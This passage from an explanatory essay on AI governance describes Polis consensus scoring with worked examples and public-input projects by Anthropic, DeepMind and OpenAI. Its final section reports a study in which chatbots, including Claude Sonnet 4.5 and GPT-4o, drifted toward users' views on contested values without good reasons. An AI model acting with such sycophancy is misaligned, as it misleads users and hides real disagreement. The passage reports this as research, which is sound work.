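However, engineers have two advantages that governments discussing a halt would lack. They can often settle a dispute by running the code, but no experiment can settle whether Bob is right that an AI must punish heretics. Using an IETF standard is also voluntary, so a company that loses the argument can ignore the result. Nobody could opt out of a halt on superintelligence, or of the consequences of building it. The chair would therefore have enormous power in deciding which objections the group had answered.

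### Agreement across divided groups

Eight billion people can't take part in an IETF discussion. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) imagined recording the "will of humanity" in a giant table, with a row for each person's judgements about possible futures. They acknowledged that turning the table into a decision requires a rule for combining the rows, but didn't choose one.

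Polis, an open-source tool for large online discussions, has such a rule. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They can't reply to each other, which discourages arguments. The software then sorts people who vote alike into a few groups and looks for statements that every group supports. For each group, it calculates

(A + 1)/(V + 2),

where V is the number of people in the group who voted on the statement and A is the number who agreed. It then multiplies the results for all the groups to get a *group-informed consensus* score between 0 and 1. The added 1 and 2 smooth the rate of agreement, so that one early vote in favour counts as 67 per cent agreement instead of 100 per cent.

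Suppose 1,000 people are split into groups of 900 and 100, and everyone votes on two statements. The scores in the table leave out the smoothing, which makes almost no difference in groups of this size.

| Statement | Agreement in group of 900 | Agreement in group of 100 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should halt AI development | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 |
| Governments should require outside audits | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

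The halt is more popular, but audits score higher because both groups support them. A simple majority rule would let the larger group ignore the smaller one.

The score gives small groups a lot of influence. Ten more supporters of the halt in the group of 100 would raise its score from 0.18 to 0.27, while ten more in the group of 900 would barely change it. This influence is useful if the smaller group is a minority that others often ignore, but less so if its members are fanatics who reject every reasonable proposal.

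The result also depends on how the software divides people into groups. Throughout the next table, the same 830 people support the halt and the same 170 don't.

| How the 1,000 people are divided | Agreement in each group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups with the same mix of opinions | 83% and 83% | 0.69 |
| The groups of 900 and 100 above | 90% and 20% | 0.18 |
| All supporters in one group, everyone else in the other | 100% and 0% | Nearly 0 |

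Polis draws its groups from votes on all the statements, so the choice of statements can change any one statement's score. If most of the statements are about jobs, the groups may divide workers from employers, and opinions on a halt could be similar in both. If most are about extinction, supporters and opponents of a halt may end up in different groups. Organisers usually write the first few statements, which gives them some influence over the result even if they count every vote honestly.

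More groups also mean a lower score. A statement with 70 per cent agreement in each of five groups scores only 0.17. The score is therefore good for ranking statements within one discussion, but no particular score marks where consensus begins.

### What happened when AI companies asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to help write a constitution for an AI model, a list of principles that the model learns to follow during training. About 1,000 Americans took part in the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. Polis sorted participants into two groups, which agreed on most statements. The groups disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, and researchers left that statement out of the constitution.

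About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Models trained on each constitution did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias. The project remained an experiment, although Anthropic later used a principle from it about disability rights in its Claude 3 models. The participants were all Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of humanity, while people in many other countries use Claude.

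In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine in *Science*. It is an AI mediator that writes statements for small groups. Each member gives an opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age. One model drafts several statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and pick a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the AI revises it.

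More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the studies. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The human mediators weren't professionals, so a skilled diplomat might have done better. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with about 200 people chosen to represent the British population. No government had promised to adopt any of the results.

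OpenAI went further in 2025, when it asked just over 1,000 people in several countries about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants ranked different answers to controversial requests and explained their choices. OpenAI found that they mostly agreed with the document, and revised it to address some of the disagreements. But it declined, for example, to relax its rules on political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the danger of mass persuasion.

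OpenAI may well have been right about this, but it means the company consulted the public and kept the final decision for itself. The questions were in English, so most of humanity couldn't have answered them. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that people affected by AI need institutions through which they can contest and change decisions about it. None of these projects gave participants that power.

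The three projects also dealt with fairly easy questions, such as how a chatbot should discuss politics, where a company can correct a badly chosen rule. None of them asked people whether anyone should build superintelligence. Much more depends on that question, and agreement would probably be harder to find.

### Can AI hide disagreement?

AI tools might also make people seem to agree more than they do. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that chatbots' sycophancy hides disagreements between users, a problem they call *sycophantic consensus*.

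Suppose a chatbot agrees with every user, and 60 per cent of users support a halt to AI development while 40 per cent oppose it. No user hears a good argument from the other side, yet the chatbot seems to represent public opinion perfectly because 60 per cent of its answers favour the halt.

Vishwarupe and his colleagues want AI systems to admit the limits of a view, point out when values conflict, and change their position only for good reasons. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 trials) and GPT-4o (100 trials) on questions about contested values. Both models tended to move towards the user's view, and they did poorly on a measure of whether they had good reasons to. The test was small, and the researchers acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as a good reason. It also covered conversations with one person at a time, so it isn't direct evidence about systems like the Habermas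 Machine.

But a mediator that looks for statements everyone will endorse may similarly favour vague ones. For example, someone who wants a permanent ban and someone who wants to race ahead could both endorse the statement "companies should develop powerful AI at a responsible pace", she because she thinks the only responsible pace is zero and he because he thinks companies are responsible already. If 95 per cent of people in each of two groups agreed with the statement, it would get a high Polis score of 0.90, though the groups might be completely divided about a halt.

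Human diplomats write vague statements too, sometimes on purpose. The Habermas Machine has some protection against vagueness, because members can criticise a draft that ignores their concerns, and the researchers found that its revisions took account of minority criticisms. Researchers could also ask everyone who endorses a statement whether it would permit a particular policy, such as a five-year halt. If they split evenly, they have agreed on the wording but not on what governments should do.
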